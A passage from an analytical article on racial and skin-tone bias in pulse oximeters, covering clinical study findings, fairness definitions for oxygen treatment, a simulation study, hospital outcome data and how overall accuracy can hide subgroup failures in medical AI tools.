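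Averages are even more misleading for the five devices that Martin and colleagues tested, which all read too low at high saturations and too high at low ones. The upward shift on dark skin therefore made readings more accurate in patients who were well and less accurate in patients who were not. In EquiOx, another prospective study of critically ill adults with careful data on skin tone, the 631 patients in San Francisco also often had readings below their true saturation. The American College of Cardiology's *Evaluating Pulse Oximeter Bias Across a Range of Skin Pigment* (2025) describes the error as less negative in darker skin, so the oximeter would look better on dark skin if judged by average error alone. Only 14% of the patients had dark skin, according to MIMS's *Skin pigmentation affects pulse oximeter performance*, and the lead investigator called for studies with more such patients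 and more readings at low saturations.

The root mean square error has the same weakness. It combines the average error and the spread as √(μ² + σ²). With a spread of 3 points, an average error of 1 point raises it only from 3.0 to 3.2. Martin and colleagues found no clear pattern in this measure across skin tones, even where rates of missed low oxygen differed greatly.

A better criterion would compare patients at the same true saturation. Among patients whose oxygen is low enough to need treatment, each group should have the same chance of a falsely reassuring reading. Rountree and colleagues in effect switch to this kind of comparison when they discuss treatment, where they assume that errors tend to be larger in dark-skinned patients at every saturation below the treatment cutoff. They need that assumption to conclude that treatment is unequal, because a difference in average error would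 not be enough to show this.

### What clinical studies have found

Researchers had reported a gap in 1990 and 2005, but a comparison using hospital records made the problem widely known. In a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Sjoding and colleagues (2020) compared oximeter readings with arterial samples taken within ten minutes of them, in patients who identified as Black or white. One cohort was inpatients receiving oxygen at the University of Michigan Hospital between January and July 2020, with 10,789 paired measurements from 1,333 white and 276 Black patients. The other came from intensive care units at 178 hospitals in 2014 and 2015, with 37,308 pairs from 7,342 white and 1,050 Black patients.

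Most clinicians would find a reading between 92% and 96% acceptable, but some of these readings went with a true saturation below 88%. In Michigan, this happened in 88 of 749 readings in Black patients (11.7%) and 99 of 2,778 in white patients (3.6%). Adjusting these figures for age, sex and the state of the patient's circulation hardly changed them. In the other hospitals, it happened in 160 of 939 readings in Black patients (17.0%) and 546 of 8,795 in white patients (6.2%). Rountree and colleagues give the rates as 18% and 6%, close to those from the other hospitals.

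These rates are the share of readings between 92% and 96% that were taken when true saturation was below 88%, so they depend partly on how common hypoxemia is in each group. Suppose an oximeter works identically in two groups and shows between 92% and 96% for 30% of measurements with true hypoxemia and 60% of the others. If 5% of measurements in one group and 10% in the other are truly below 88%, the rates of occult hypoxemia will be 2.6% and 5.3%. The second rate is about twice the first only because hypoxemia is more common in that group.

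That could explain part of the gap that Sjoding and colleagues found, but probably not all of it. They also calculated the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen measurement with hypoxemia has a lower reading than a randomly chosen one without it. This area doesn't depend on how common hypoxemia is. It was 0.84 for Black patients and 0.89 for white patients, so the oximeter was worse at distinguishing measurements with hypoxemia from those without it in Black patients.

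Patwari and colleagues used the same multicenter database, so their results are a closer look at much of the same evidence, not independent confirmation. Newer studies that measured skin tone and took both readings at the same moment provide better confirmation.

Starnes, Welch and colleagues (2025), in *Pulse Oximetry and Skin Tone in Children (POSTer-Child)*, studied 320 patients under 21 who were having a cardiac catheterization. They measured skin tone with an instrument and tested two hospital oximeters, made by Nellcor and Masimo. The average error rose from 0.9 points in the lightest group to 2.4 in the darkest with the Nellcor, and from 1.4 to 3.7 with the Masimo. The spread of the errors also rose, from 2.4 to 3.5 points with the Nellcor and from 3.0 to 3.9 with the Masimo. This suggests that grouping people by race doesn't fully explain the wider spread in Black patients, although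 the darkest group still ranged from brown to very dark skin.

*Inferential Validity of Digital Health Measures* (2026) analyzes OpenOximetry data in which readings agreed acceptably with arterial saturation on average. But observations with occult hypoxemia were about three times as common in participants with dark skin as in those with light or medium skin.

Martin and colleagues instead took measurements with a true saturation of 92% or less and estimated how often the device would show more than 94%. The guidance for England's home monitoring scheme told COVID-19 patients to seek medical help at a reading of 94% or below, so a patient with one of these falsely high readings would have no reason to call. With the worst of the five devices, this happened an estimated 62.2% of the time on dark skin and 26.9% of the time on light skin.

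| Study | Grouping | What counts as a miss | White or lightest group | Black or darkest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sjoding and colleagues, Michigan | Race | True value below 88%, among readings of 92–96% | 3.6% | 11.7% |
| Sjoding and colleagues, 178 hospitals | Race | Same | 6.2% | 17.0% |
| Starnes and colleagues, Nellcor | Measured skin tone | True value below 88%, among readings of 92% or more | 0% (0 of 81) | 7.1% (4 of 56) |
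| Starnes and colleagues, Masimo | Measured skin tone | Same | 3.4% (3 of 88) | 8.3% (5 of 60) |
| *Inferential Validity of Digital Health Measures* | Skin tone | Reading of 90% or more with a true value below 90% | 6.6% | 18.9% |
| Martin and colleagues, range over five devices | Measured skin tone | Reading above 94%, among true values of 92% or less | 1.2–26.9% | 7.6–62.2% |

The rows use different definitions, so the percentages are not comparable across studies, and the counts in children are tiny. But the darker group does worse in every row, across at least six oximeter models and patients of very different ages.

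Martin and colleagues nonetheless object to the simple view that oximeters work worse on dark skin. False alarms became less common as skin got darker, and a device that generally read low missed few cases of low oxygen at any skin tone. If these were the only differences, the problem would be a shift in the readings, which a different cutoff could correct. But the devices also tended to be worse overall at separating low from acceptable oxygen on darker skin, and changing the cutoff cannot fix that.

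Not every study finds a gap. Martin and colleagues cite a study of 400 hospital patients in Australia and New Zealand in which skin tone made no difference, though the researchers judged skin tone subjectively. *Laser-based pulse oximetry eliminates pigmentation effects on oxygen saturation measurements* notes that published reports conflict on how large the bias is and on whether some types of oximeter have it at all. Because devices differ so much, a result for one model is weak evidence about another.

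### From a reading to a diagnosis

Once a hospital or laboratory records a reading, other people use it for purposes that have little to do with the original patient. The November 2026 study of sleep apnea shows how an error can carry over into these later uses. In sleep apnea, a person's breathing repeatedly stops or becomes shallow during the night. Clinicians judge its severity by how many of these events occur per hour, and a common scoring rule counts a reduction in airflow only if the oximeter reading also falls by at least 4%.

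The researchers used two large American cohorts, the Multi-Ethnic Study of Atherosclerosis and the Sleep Heart Health Study. As Healthcare in Europe reported, the proportion of airflow events that met the 4% rule was 21% lower in Black than in white participants in the first cohort and 20% lower in the second. When the researchers scored severity by heart rate response instead, they found no comparable racial difference.

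The error has to change with saturation to cause this, as the optics predict. If an oximeter always read two points too high, a fall from 96% to 92% would appear as a fall from 98% to 94%, and the event would still count. In the earlier example, dark skin lowered R by 8%, which also makes every fall in the reading 8% smaller. A true fall of 4.2 points would then show as 3.9, and the event would not count.

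The study doesn't prove that the sensor is to blame. It compared people by race, and its two alternative measures, airflow and heart rate, don't directly measure arterial oxygen. Black participants might have had smaller true falls in oxygen for some other reason. However, the oxygen-based score looks doubtful because, among Black participants in both cohorts, the heart-rate measure was associated with later cardiovascular events or death, while the oxygen-based measures were not significantly associated with them.

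If the whole difference does come from the oximeter, some patients will end up in the wrong severity category. Moderate sleep apnea conventionally starts at 15 events an hour. A patient who should score 18 would score about 14 and be diagnosed with mild disease.

That diagnosis may later become a training label. Suppose developers build a model that estimates the severity of sleep apnea from the sound of someone's breathing. Skin color does not affect a microphone's recording, but if the developers train the model on oximeter-based scores, it can learn to predict lower severity for any sound or other input correlated with dark skin. Testing it on more patients scored the same way would not expose the problem, because a model that reproduced the undercount perfectly would get a perfect result.

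### The group label is also a measurement

To find an error that differs between groups, researchers need to know which group each patient belongs to. Hospital records of this are often poor. *Standardization and accuracy of race and ethnicity data* (Tsalidis, Bharadwaj and Shen, 2025) collects evidence on how American hospitals record race and ethnicity, including that clerks have sometimes guessed them from a patient's appearance or last name. In a survey at two New York City clinics, 33% of respondents at one and 22% at the other identified themselves differently from how the clinic's database listed them.

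Race and ethnicity entries are missing as often as they are wrong. In two large American health databases, about a quarter of records listed them as "unknown" or "declined to answer". A New York City health system had no race or ethnicity recorded for 57.9% of its 2.5 million patients. Among patients who recorded their own, 66.5% chose different categories from those already in their records.

If the mistakes in the labels have nothing to do with the oximeter's error, they make the groups look more alike than they are. Suppose the true rate of occult hypoxemia is 12% in Black patients and 4% in white patients. Suppose also that 20% of the patients whom the records list as Black are actually white, and 5% of those listed as white are actually Black. The records will show

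Black: 0.80 × 12% + 0.20 × 4% = 10.4%

white: 0.95 × 4% + 0.05 × 12% = 4.4%

The gap has shrunk from 8 points to 6. The researchers would need nearly 80% more patients to detect the smaller gap with the same power. A dataset could therefore appear to include enough Black patients but have too few to detect the gap.

Errors in race labels probably do less damage to comparisons between Black and white patients. When researchers compared records for people who had been patients at two different hospitals, the records usually agreed on who was Black and who was white, but agreed much less often about everyone else. The errors are therefore worst for groups such as Native Americans and Pacific Islanders, which also tend to have the fewest records.

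Pooling data from several hospitals is also difficult because they may record race and ethnicity differently. Tsalidis and colleagues describe a project that is combining records from more than 100,000 critically ill patients. Some of its sites offer over 100 subcategories of ethnicity. Some give multiracial patients a single "multiracial" option, while others let them tick every category that applies, so the same person could be placed in different groups at different hospitals.

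More accurate records of race would help researchers study discrimination, because staff may respond to a patient's perceived race. These records would be less useful for studying oximeter errors, which would require hospitals to record skin tone.

### Why more patients do not remove the error

Random errors average out as a sample grows, but errors that all lean in the same direction do not. If readings in a group are too high by μ on average and scatter with a standard deviation of σ, the typical error in the average of n independent readings is

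√(μ² + σ²/n)

If a device reads 2 points too high on average and its errors have a standard deviation of 3 points, the root-mean-square error of the average is 2.2 points for ten readings and 2.0 for ten thousand. The 95% margin of error shrinks from about 1.9 points to 0.06, so the larger study's average would be very precise but still two points too high.

A larger sample does help when each reading comes with an arterial measurement. Researchers can then subtract the true value from the reading to estimate the average error, μ, for each group, and more patients make that estimate more precise. Sjoding and colleagues did this with blood samples that hospitals had already taken for other reasons. Without those samples, if both groups had an average reading of 95% but the true average was 93% in dark-skinned patients and 95% in light-skinned patients, the two groups would look equally healthy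 in the records.

Arterial samples are available only for some patients, mostly very sick ones, and findings from them may not apply to everyone else. Martin and colleagues tested home oximeters in intensive care because they could get arterial blood there, and they warn that poor circulation in the patients' fingers may have made the effect of skin tone larger than it would be at home.

A single blood sample also can't establish whether a pulse oximeter will be reliable for an individual patient. *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients* examined patients in American veterans' hospitals whose oximeter reading had recently matched an arterial sample. For white patients, the match gave some reassurance that a later normal reading was not missing a saturation below 88%. It gave less reassurance for Black patients, because their readings were more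 biased and less consistent.

Removing the error requires a change to the instrument. Benner and colleagues favor lasers, which they estimate would reduce occult hypoxemia by 83% in Black patients and 65% in white patients, whose skin also contains melanin. The estimate is speculative because they drew a straight line through the average errors of two groups and extended it to skin with no melanin. A pilot study reported that a laser-based oximeter eliminated the effect of pigmentation, but Blaney and Fantini caution that dark skin can weaken the signal even with lasers. A manufacturer would again need arterial samples from enough people with dark skin to find out how much of the gap remained.

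## Treatment, or how a wrong reading becomes unequal care

Suppose a hospital gives oxygen to every patient whose oximeter reading is below 90% and to nobody else. Rountree and colleagues write this kind of rule as

Z = 1 if W* < w₀, and Z = 0 otherwise

where Z is treatment, W* is the reading and w₀ is the cutoff. A patient with a true saturation of 87% should get oxygen, and will get it unless the oximeter reads at least 3 points too high. If the errors average zero and have a standard deviation of 3 points, the chance of getting oxygen is 84%. If the oximeter reads 2 points too high on average on dark skin, with the same scatter, a dark-skinned patient with the same blood oxygen has only a 63% chance.

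Overreading matters most just below the cutoff. At a true saturation of 80%, both patients would have more than a 99% chance of getting oxygen. Even if the average error on dark skin grew to 4 points there, the patient with dark skin would still have about a 98% chance.

Rountree and colleagues conclude that, among patients who need oxygen, those with dark skin are less likely to get it than those with light skin. This follows from the larger errors on dark skin only if both groups have a similar mix of mild and severe cases. If most of the dark-skinned patients had an actual oxygen saturation of 80% and most of the light-skinned patients 87%, the dark-skinned group could get oxygen more often despite the less accurate readings.

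One proposed remedy is to treat everyone sooner. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes* describes a suggestion to raise the target range for all patients from 92–96% to 94–98%. In the example, moving the cutoff from 90% to 92% would raise the two patients' chances to 95% and 84%, roughly halving the gap. But more patients would get oxygen they didn't need, and some would end up with too much in their blood.

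### Three definitions of equal treatment

Whether a hospital treats two groups equally depends on which patients are in the comparison. Demographic parity compares everyone, while equality of opportunity compares only the patients who truly need oxygen:

P(Z = 1 | W < w₀, A = a) is the same for every group a

Here W is true saturation and A is the group. Equalized odds adds the same requirement for patients who don't need oxygen.

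Suppose a hospital has 1,000 light-skinned patients, of whom 100 need oxygen, and 1,000 dark-skinned patients, of whom 150 need it. The first row of the table shows the light-skinned patients, and the other rows show the dark-skinned patients under three arrangements.

| | Need oxygen and get it | Don't need oxygen but get it | Share of everyone who gets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light skin | 90 of 100 (90%) | 90 of 900 (10%) | 18% |
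| Dark skin, same cutoff | 105 of 150 (70%) | 75 of 850 (9%) | 18% |
| Dark skin, higher cutoff | 135 of 150 (90%) | 170 of 850 (20%) | 30.5% |
| Dark skin, equally good oximeter | 135 of 150 (90%) | 85 of 850 (10%) | 22% |

With the same cutoff for everyone, the hospital satisfies demographic parity exactly, even though 30% of the dark-skinned patients who need oxygen go without it. A higher cutoff for dark-skinned patients achieves equality of opportunity but doubles their rate of unnecessary treatment, so it fails equalized odds. Only the better oximeter satisfies both equality of opportunity and equalized odds. It fails demographic parity, as it should, because more of the dark-skinned patients are ill.

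Equality of opportunity is a sensible standard for oxygen if missing a patient who needs it is much worse than treating one who doesn't. It is less suitable for a scarce treatment or a drug with serious side effects, because it doesn't limit unnecessary treatment. Rountree and colleagues warn that setting different oxygen thresholds by race could create new disparities.

At a fixed cutoff, the home oximeters that Martin and colleagues tested missed more cases of low oxygen in people with darker skin and raised fewer false alarms for them, so the devices would fail both conditions of equalized odds. But hospital staff did not use those readings to make decisions, so the study measured missed detection, not missed treatment.

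### Unequal readings and unequal decisions

When Black patients at a hospital do worse than white patients, Rountree and colleagues suggest looking for two causes. The first, which they call systemic racial bias, is that staff treat the groups differently at the same oximeter reading. The second is that staff follow the readings, but the oximeter gives the groups different readings at the same true oxygen saturation. The researchers assume that race has no biological influence on the outcome, and would revisit that assumption only if the data supported neither explanation.

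Their test for systemic bias is whether treatment is independent of race once the reading is known:

Z ⊥ A | W*

An analyst can check this with a logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of treatment depend on both the reading and race. If the coefficient for race is clearly different from zero, patients of different races with the same reading are getting different care. The Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel test can check for the same disparity without assuming a particular mathematical relationship between readings and treatment. It sorts patients by reading, compares treatment between racial groups at each reading and pools the comparisons.

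To test the oximeter, the analyst compares paired values of W* and W in each group, as Sjoding and colleagues did. When there are no arterial samples, ruling out other sources of bias can provide some evidence of measurement error, according to Rountree and colleagues. That evidence would be fairly weak, because an analyst can rule out only the explanations they have thought of.

The test for systemic bias works well if staff look only at the oximeter, but they usually also notice whether a patient is breathless or confused. When an oximeter overreads in one group, patients in that group are sicker than other patients with the same reading. Staff who responded to symptoms without racial bias would therefore treat them more often, so equal treatment at the same reading could be a sign of bias.

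Suppose, for example, that among patients with a reading of 93%, 5% of the light-skinned ones and 15% of the dark-skinned ones are truly hypoxemic. If staff give oxygen to 80% of hypoxemic patients and 20% of the rest, whatever their skin tone, they will treat 23% of the light-skinned patients and 29% of the dark-skinned ones. Now suppose staff are a fifth less likely to treat a dark-skinned patient than a light-skinned patient in the same condition. They will treat 64% of the hypoxemic dark-skinned patients and 16% of the other dark-skinned patients, or 23% overall, so the test would find no difference between the groups.

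A study from Nottingham, England, suggests that this problem is real. *Differential pulse oximetry readings between ethnic groups and delayed transfer* (Crooks, West and colleagues, 2022) examined the last measurements taken from 748 adults with COVID-19 before they moved to intensive care. The median oximeter reading was 94% in every ethnic group, but median arterial saturation was 94.4% in white patients, 93.0% in Black and mixed-ethnicity patients and 91.6% in Indian and Pakistani patients. Patients from other ethnic groups were also taking about 3.5 more breaths per minute than white patients, after adjustment for age, sex, vaccination and weekend admission.

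Crooks and colleagues think that falsely high readings delayed some transfers. Their data fit that explanation, but the study didn't measure the delay, and the groups were small (48 Black or mixed-ethnicity patients and 53 Indian or Pakistani patients). About a quarter of patients had no recorded arterial saturation. The results are better evidence that patients with the same reading were not equally ill than that falsely high readings delayed transfers.

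An analyst could deal with this by comparing patients with the same reading, arterial saturation and breathing rate. But arterial samples come mostly from patients staff already worry about, so the comparison would leave out many people whose illness nobody noticed.

Gottlieb and colleagues tried to separate the two causes using intensive care records from a Boston hospital. Their study included 2,667 white, 207 Black, 112 Hispanic and 83 Asian patients, according to Brigham and Women's Hospital's *Racial Disparities in Care Tied to Differences in Pulse Oximeter Performance* (2022). All were receiving oxygen through a nasal tube and had arterial measurements. Average oximeter readings were 97.6% in Black patients and 96.7% in white patients, according to NEJM Journal Watch, and the Black, Hispanic and Asian patients received less oxygen than the white patients. Ganga, who summarized the study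 for the medical site Consultant360, writes that race and ethnicity no longer predicted the oxygen rate once the researchers controlled for the gap between each patient's average oximeter reading and average arterial saturation.

This suggests that staff were mostly responding to misleading readings. It doesn't rule out biased decisions, because the minority groups were small enough that a modest bias could have gone undetected. The study also looked only at how much oxygen patients received after staff had decided to give them some, so it can't show whether staff withheld oxygen from others who needed it.

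### An experiment on simulated patients

Simulated data avoid some of these problems because the researchers know which biases are present. Rountree and colleagues built a dataset that closely follows the one from Sjoding and colleagues. Each patient had a true saturation, an oximeter reading, a treatment decision and an outcome, which was whether the patient needed a mechanical ventilator. They simulated an oximeter that overread more in Black patients, especially at low saturations, and staff who were less likely to treat Black patients than other patients with the same reading.

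Under a strict treatment rule based on oximeter readings, 24.0% of hypoxemic Black patients and 7.0% of hypoxemic white patients went without oxygen. The study then compared how many patients in each group needed a ventilator when treatment followed the oximeter and when it followed true saturation.

| | Ventilated, treatment by oximeter | Ventilated, treatment by true saturation |
|---|---|---|
| White patients | 5.9% | 5.8% |
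| Black patients | 13.4% | 8.4% |

Rountree and colleagues attribute the 2.6-point gap in the right-hand column to systemic bias, and its increase to 7.5 points in the left-hand column to the oximeter.

They next switched each bias on and off separately, which gave four datasets. All four had enough information on both groups to pass the study's threshold for representativeness.

| | Both biases | Measurement only | Systemic only | Neither |
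|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average oximeter error, Black patients | 3.3 points | 3.3 points | 1.4 points | 1.4 points |
| Average oximeter error, white patients | 1.3 points | 1.3 points | 1.3 points | 1.3 points |
| Hypoxemic Black patients treated | 64.9% | 73.9% | 68.6% | 82.9% |
| Hypoxemic white patients treated | 82.5% | 79.5% | 83.4% | 83.0% |
| P-value for lower treatment of Black patients | 0.00002 | 0.10 | 0.006 | 0.50 |
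| Race coefficient at the same reading | −0.655 | 0.014 | −0.756 | −0.142 |
| Ventilation gap (Black minus white) | 5.1 points | 5.0 points | 2.6 points | 1.8 points |

The test for systemic bias worked as intended. The race coefficient was strongly negative in the two datasets with biased staff, where a Black patient's odds of treatment were about half those of a white patient with the same reading. It was close to zero in the dataset with only measurement bias, and the smaller coefficient in the dataset with neither bias was not significant. As far as the paper describes them, the simulated staff didn't respond to symptoms, so the experiment doesn't address the problem of hidden illness.

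The tests for unequal treatment were less dependable. Rountree and colleagues counted a result as significant only if its p-value was below 0.01. In the systemic-only dataset, their separate test for equality of opportunity had a p-value of 0.011, so it narrowly failed to detect a 15-point treatment gap that they had deliberately created.

The measurement-only dataset showed no significant treatment gap by either test. The oximeter overread by 2 points more in Black patients, and hypoxemic Black patients were less likely to get oxygen, 73.9% against 79.5%. Detecting a difference of that size with 80% power would take about 890 truly hypoxemic patients per group at the usual 5% level, or about 1,140 with a one-sided test at the 1% level. The reported test results imply that the dataset had only a little over 200 per group, which gives less than a one-in-three chance of detecting the gap even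 at the 5% level.

The dataset passed the information threshold because that threshold is for detecting a difference in average oximeter error. Every paired measurement helps detect that difference, including those from healthy patients. Only hypoxemic patients help detect a difference in treatment, and each contributes just a yes or a no. In the English intensive care study, 1.7% of arterial measurements were below 88%. At that rate, a hospital would need about 53,000 measurements per group to find 890 below 88%, and more if some came from the same patient. An evaluator could therefore show that an oximeter is biased, find no significant difference in treatment, and wrongly conclude that the bias is harmless.

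The treatment gap was also much smaller in this dataset than the 17 points under the strict rule. A likely reason is that treatment in the four datasets is partly random. Even with both biases off, about 17% of hypoxemic patients in each group got no oxygen. If staff follow readings only loosely, errors in the readings change fewer decisions.

### Why the outcome formula gives zero

Rountree and colleagues also try to calculate how much worse outcomes become because of unequal treatment. They start by splitting a group's average risk into two parts:

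average risk = (risk with treatment × share treated) + (risk without treatment × share untreated)

They then assume that treatment lowers everyone's risk by the same amount, τ, and that there are no other biases. If the groups would also have had the same risk without treatment, the difference in outcome is

Δ = τ × (share of white patients treated − share of Black patients treated)

In the measurement-only dataset, τ was 0.0285 and Black patients got oxygen slightly more often than white patients overall, by 0.24 percentage points. The oximeter therefore accounts for about −0.01 points of the ventilation gap under the formula, but the actual gap was 5 points and significant. With both biases on, the formula explains only 0.35 points of the 5.1-point gap.

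One reason is that the formula uses the share of all patients who get treatment, so it doesn't reflect whether the right patients are getting it. In the earlier example of 2,000 patients, 18% of each group got oxygen with a single cutoff, so the formula would give zero. Suppose that among patients who need oxygen, 20% of those who get it and 40% of those who don't later need a ventilator, and that nobody else needs one. Then 22 of the 1,000 light-skinned patients and 39 of the 1,000 dark-skinned patients end up on a ventilator. If the oximeter worked equally well for both groups, the number of dark-skinned patients on a ventilator would be 33. Missed treatment therefore accounts for 0.6 percentage points of the 1.7-point gap, and the higher rate of illness accounts for the other 1.1.

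The formula also assumes that oxygen helps everyone equally, when it should help hypoxemic patients far more than people with normal saturation. A better calculation would multiply the share of the group that needs oxygen by its shortfall in treatment and by the benefit to those patients:

0.15 × (0.90 − 0.70) × (0.40 − 0.20) = 0.006

This gives the correct 0.6 points, although a full calculation would also include any effect of oxygen on patients who didn't need it.

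The third problem is the assumption that, within each group, treatment is unrelated to prognosis. This assumption lets an analyst estimate the benefit of oxygen by comparing patients who got it with patients who didn't. The treatment rule breaks it by giving oxygen to patients with low readings, who tend to be sicker. In real hospital data, this comparison could therefore make oxygen look useless or even harmful.

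Some of the 5-point ventilation gap may not be due to missed treatment. The overall treatment rate among hypoxemic patients is an average of the Black and white rates, weighted by group size, so it can be used to calculate the share of those patients who were Black. That share was about 24% in the systemic-only dataset and about 48% in the measurement-only dataset. Switching on the oximeter's error seems to have roughly tripled the ratio of Black to white patients among the hypoxemic, even though skin pigmentation has no effect on true saturation in the model.

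This could happen if the simulation generated the readings first and then subtracted the error to get each patient's true saturation. A larger error would then make the simulated patients sicker. This method would also explain why the two groups got oxygen equally often overall, since their readings would be similar. If so, part of the ventilation gap comes from extra illness in the simulated Black patients. The same problem may affect the comparison under the strict rule, where the 2.6-point gap with true saturation matches the gap in the systemic-only dataset. If those figures come from the same simulated patients, the rise from 8.4% to 13.4% would overstate the harm from the oximeter.

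### What hospital records show

COVID-19 gave researchers a good opportunity to look for delays, because doctors used a specific oxygen level to decide who should get certain drugs. In *Racial and Ethnic Discrepancy in Pulse Oximetry and Delayed Identification*, Fawzy, Wu and colleagues (2022) studied 7,126 patients in the Johns Hopkins Health System. They modelled the oximeter's error using 1,216 patients with paired measurements, then applied the model to patients without them. They found 1,903 patients whose predicted true saturation had fallen to 94% or less before their reading did or staff started oxygen. They counted either event as recognition that a patient was eligible for treatment, and measured how long it took.

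At any given moment, Black patients who were still waiting were 29% less likely than white patients to be recognized as eligible, and non-Black Hispanic patients were 23% less likely. In total, 451 patients were never recognized as eligible. Among those who were, the median delay was 1.0 hour longer for Black patients than for white patients (95% confidence interval, 0.23 to 1.9 hours).

These delays depend heavily on the model, which included race. If it predicts that a Black patient's true saturation is one percentage point lower than a white patient's at the same reading, the Black patient will count as eligible at a higher reading and will usually wait longer for the reading to fall to 94%. This is a reasonable way to estimate the delay if the model is right, but it isn't independent evidence that the delay happened. Fawzy and colleagues also measured recognition of eligibility, not whether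 patients received a drug.

Their next study, *Clinical Outcomes Associated With Overestimation of Oxygen Saturation by Pulse Oximetry* (Fawzy, Wu and colleagues, 2023), dealt with both limitations. It used records from 186 American hospitals and measured when patients actually received remdesivir, an antiviral, or dexamethasone, a steroid. The main analysis included 8,635 patients who did not seem to need these drugs on arrival and later had an arterial measurement paired with an oximeter reading. A patient had an unrecognized need if the arterial value was below 94% but the oximeter showed 94% or more.

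Black patients had 46% higher odds of an unrecognized need than white patients, and Hispanic patients had 18% higher odds. Patients with an unrecognized need got their first dose after a median of 7.3 hours, compared with 6.5 hours when both measurements were low. They also had 2.4 times the odds of returning to hospital within 30 days.

| | Median hours to treatment, unrecognized need | Median hours to treatment, recognized need |
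|---|---|---|
| Black patients | 9.5 | 7.4 |
| Hispanic patients | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| White patients | 7.1 | 7.2 |

The delay appears confined to Black and Hispanic patients, but the differences between groups could easily be due to chance (p = 0.45). More than 43% of the patients with an unrecognized need were white. After the researchers accounted for unrecognized need, race was not significantly associated with time to treatment or readmission. They took this as further evidence that inaccurate oximeters were central to the racial differences in treatment.

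Differences in severity may also explain part of the delay. Patients whose two measurements were both low probably had less oxygen in their blood, on average, than patients whose oximeter still showed 94% or more. Staff may have treated them sooner because they were sicker. The analysis of treatment times adjusted for age, sex, weight and other illnesses but not for arterial saturation. A difference in severity would also fit the finding that patients with an unrecognized need died slightly less often, although that result was not statistically significant.

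It is also unclear whether late treatment caused readmissions, according to Fawzy and colleagues. Patients who never got either drug returned to hospital more often than those who did (3.7% against 2%), but the difference was not significant.

They also point out that everyone in the study had an arterial test, which could reveal the oximeter's mistake. Patients who never had one might have waited longer or never received treatment. But the study left out patients who got oxygen early because they were short of breath, and a wrong reading may have made little difference for them. The true average delay could therefore be larger or smaller than the study's estimate.

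A 2023 study from Sutter Health, a health system in Northern California, estimated a much longer delay for oxygen itself. *Racial Disparities in Pulse Oximeter Device Inaccuracy and Estimated Clinical Impact* used paired measurements in Black and white patients to estimate the oximeter's error, and then estimated its effect on 8,735 adults who came to an emergency department with COVID-19. The oximeter overestimated oxygen levels by one point more in Black patients than in white patients, and this extra error was associated with a 3.1-point lower probability of admission and a 4.5-point lower probability of getting oxygen. The estimated delay was 37 minutes for dexamethasone and more than four and a half hours for oxygen. Like the Johns Hopkins results, these figures are estimates of the error's effect, and their accuracy depends on the model used to produce them.

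Evidence on deaths is harder to interpret. The largest study in the meta-analysis, by Wong and colleagues, covered 87,971 patients and found that those with occult hypoxemia died more often in every racial group, with the largest increase among white patients. Henry and colleagues found that occult hypoxemia was associated with 36% higher odds of death in intensive care. The association did not differ significantly between racial groups, but the study had only 2,110 Black, Asian and American Indian patients to compare with 24,493 white patients.

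Both studies compared patients who had occult hypoxemia with patients who did not, and many in the second group had enough oxygen. Low oxygen is dangerous whether or not the oximeter shows it, so some of the extra deaths would probably have happened with a perfect device. To isolate the harm from a wrong reading, researchers would need to compare accurate and falsely high readings among patients with the same low arterial saturation. They would also need many more Black patients to find out whether the harm differs by race. The meta-analysis, which covered studies published through January 2024, found the evidence on unequal clinical effects insufficient for firm conclusions.

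## Whether missing subgroup data hides later harm

The claim that representation comes first is an argument about what people are able to find out:

1. Harm that falls on one group shows up only when someone looks at that group's results separately.
2. Looking separately reveals little without enough data on the group.
3. The people who make and evaluate medical devices and algorithms often don't have enough.
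4. So the harm goes unseen.

The premises are roughly right, but each has exceptions. The pulse oximeter, the usual example, fits the argument less well than people often assume, because researchers published evidence of its error on dark skin in 1990, from a study of only 54 patients.

### How much an overall score can hide

Suppose a tool is right in 95% of all cases, and a group makes up 10% of them. In 1,000 cases the tool makes 50 mistakes. All 50 could fall on the 100 people in the group, so its accuracy for them could be as low as 50%. If the group makes up only 5% of cases, 50 mistakes are enough to cover every member, and its accuracy could be zero. In general,

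lowest possible accuracy in a group = 1 − (1 − overall accuracy) / (group's share of cases)

or zero if the formula gives a negative number.

| Overall accuracy | Group is 20% of cases | 10% | 5% | 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 95% | 75% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 80% | 50% |

Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026), in *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, apply the same formula to radiology software. For example, Lunit Insight CXR, which reads chest X-rays, had an average sensitivity (the share of people with a condition whom it correctly flags) of 84% across 27 studies. Women made up 47% of the patients on average, so the sensitivity for women could have been as low as 66%. Asian patients typically made up 14% of a dataset that recorded race or ethnicity, and the sensitivity for a group of that size could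 have been zero.

The formula in these examples should use the group's share of people who have the condition, not its share of everyone tested, because sensitivity counts only people with the condition. If women were 47% of the patients but 35% of those with the disease, sensitivity for women could be as low as 54%.

The formula gives the lowest possible accuracy for the group, which a tool reaches only if it is always right for everybody else. In the first example, if the tool were right 97% of the time outside the group, its accuracy inside the group would be 77% rather than 50%. Real gaps can be much smaller than the formula allows. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) tested a model that looks for enlarged hearts on chest X-rays. About 5% of the test images came from Black patients, and the model was right for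 87% of all test images. The formula allows an accuracy as low as zero for Black patients, but the actual figure was 83%.

The table also supports an objection to the argument, because a high enough overall score can rule out a very large failure for a group even without separate results for it. A tool that is right 99% of the time must be right at least 90% of the time for a group that makes up a tenth of cases. However, this guaranteed minimum falls quickly as groups get smaller, and it covers only the people in the test. If the test left a group out, the overall score puts no limit on how badly the tool performs for that group.

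### Why complaints did not expose the oximeter

Reports about individual patients might also reveal harm, without anybody comparing groups. A nurse who sees a device misread a patient can report it to the FDA. In their presentation *Pulse Oximeters*, Lee and Patel of the FDA describe two searches of the oximeter reports the agency received between January 2000 and late August 2022.

The first search found 635 reports, including 296 deaths. Reviewers read the reports of deaths and those containing the word "skin", and judged that 99 might involve an inaccurate reading. Three of those mentioned African American race and three mentioned skin pigmentation. Another search, for words such as "inaccurate" and "incorrect", led to 1,398 reports that might involve a wrong reading. Five mentioned that the patient was African American and seven that the patient was white. Of the 1,398 reports, 1,198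 (86%) had too little information to tell why the reading was wrong.

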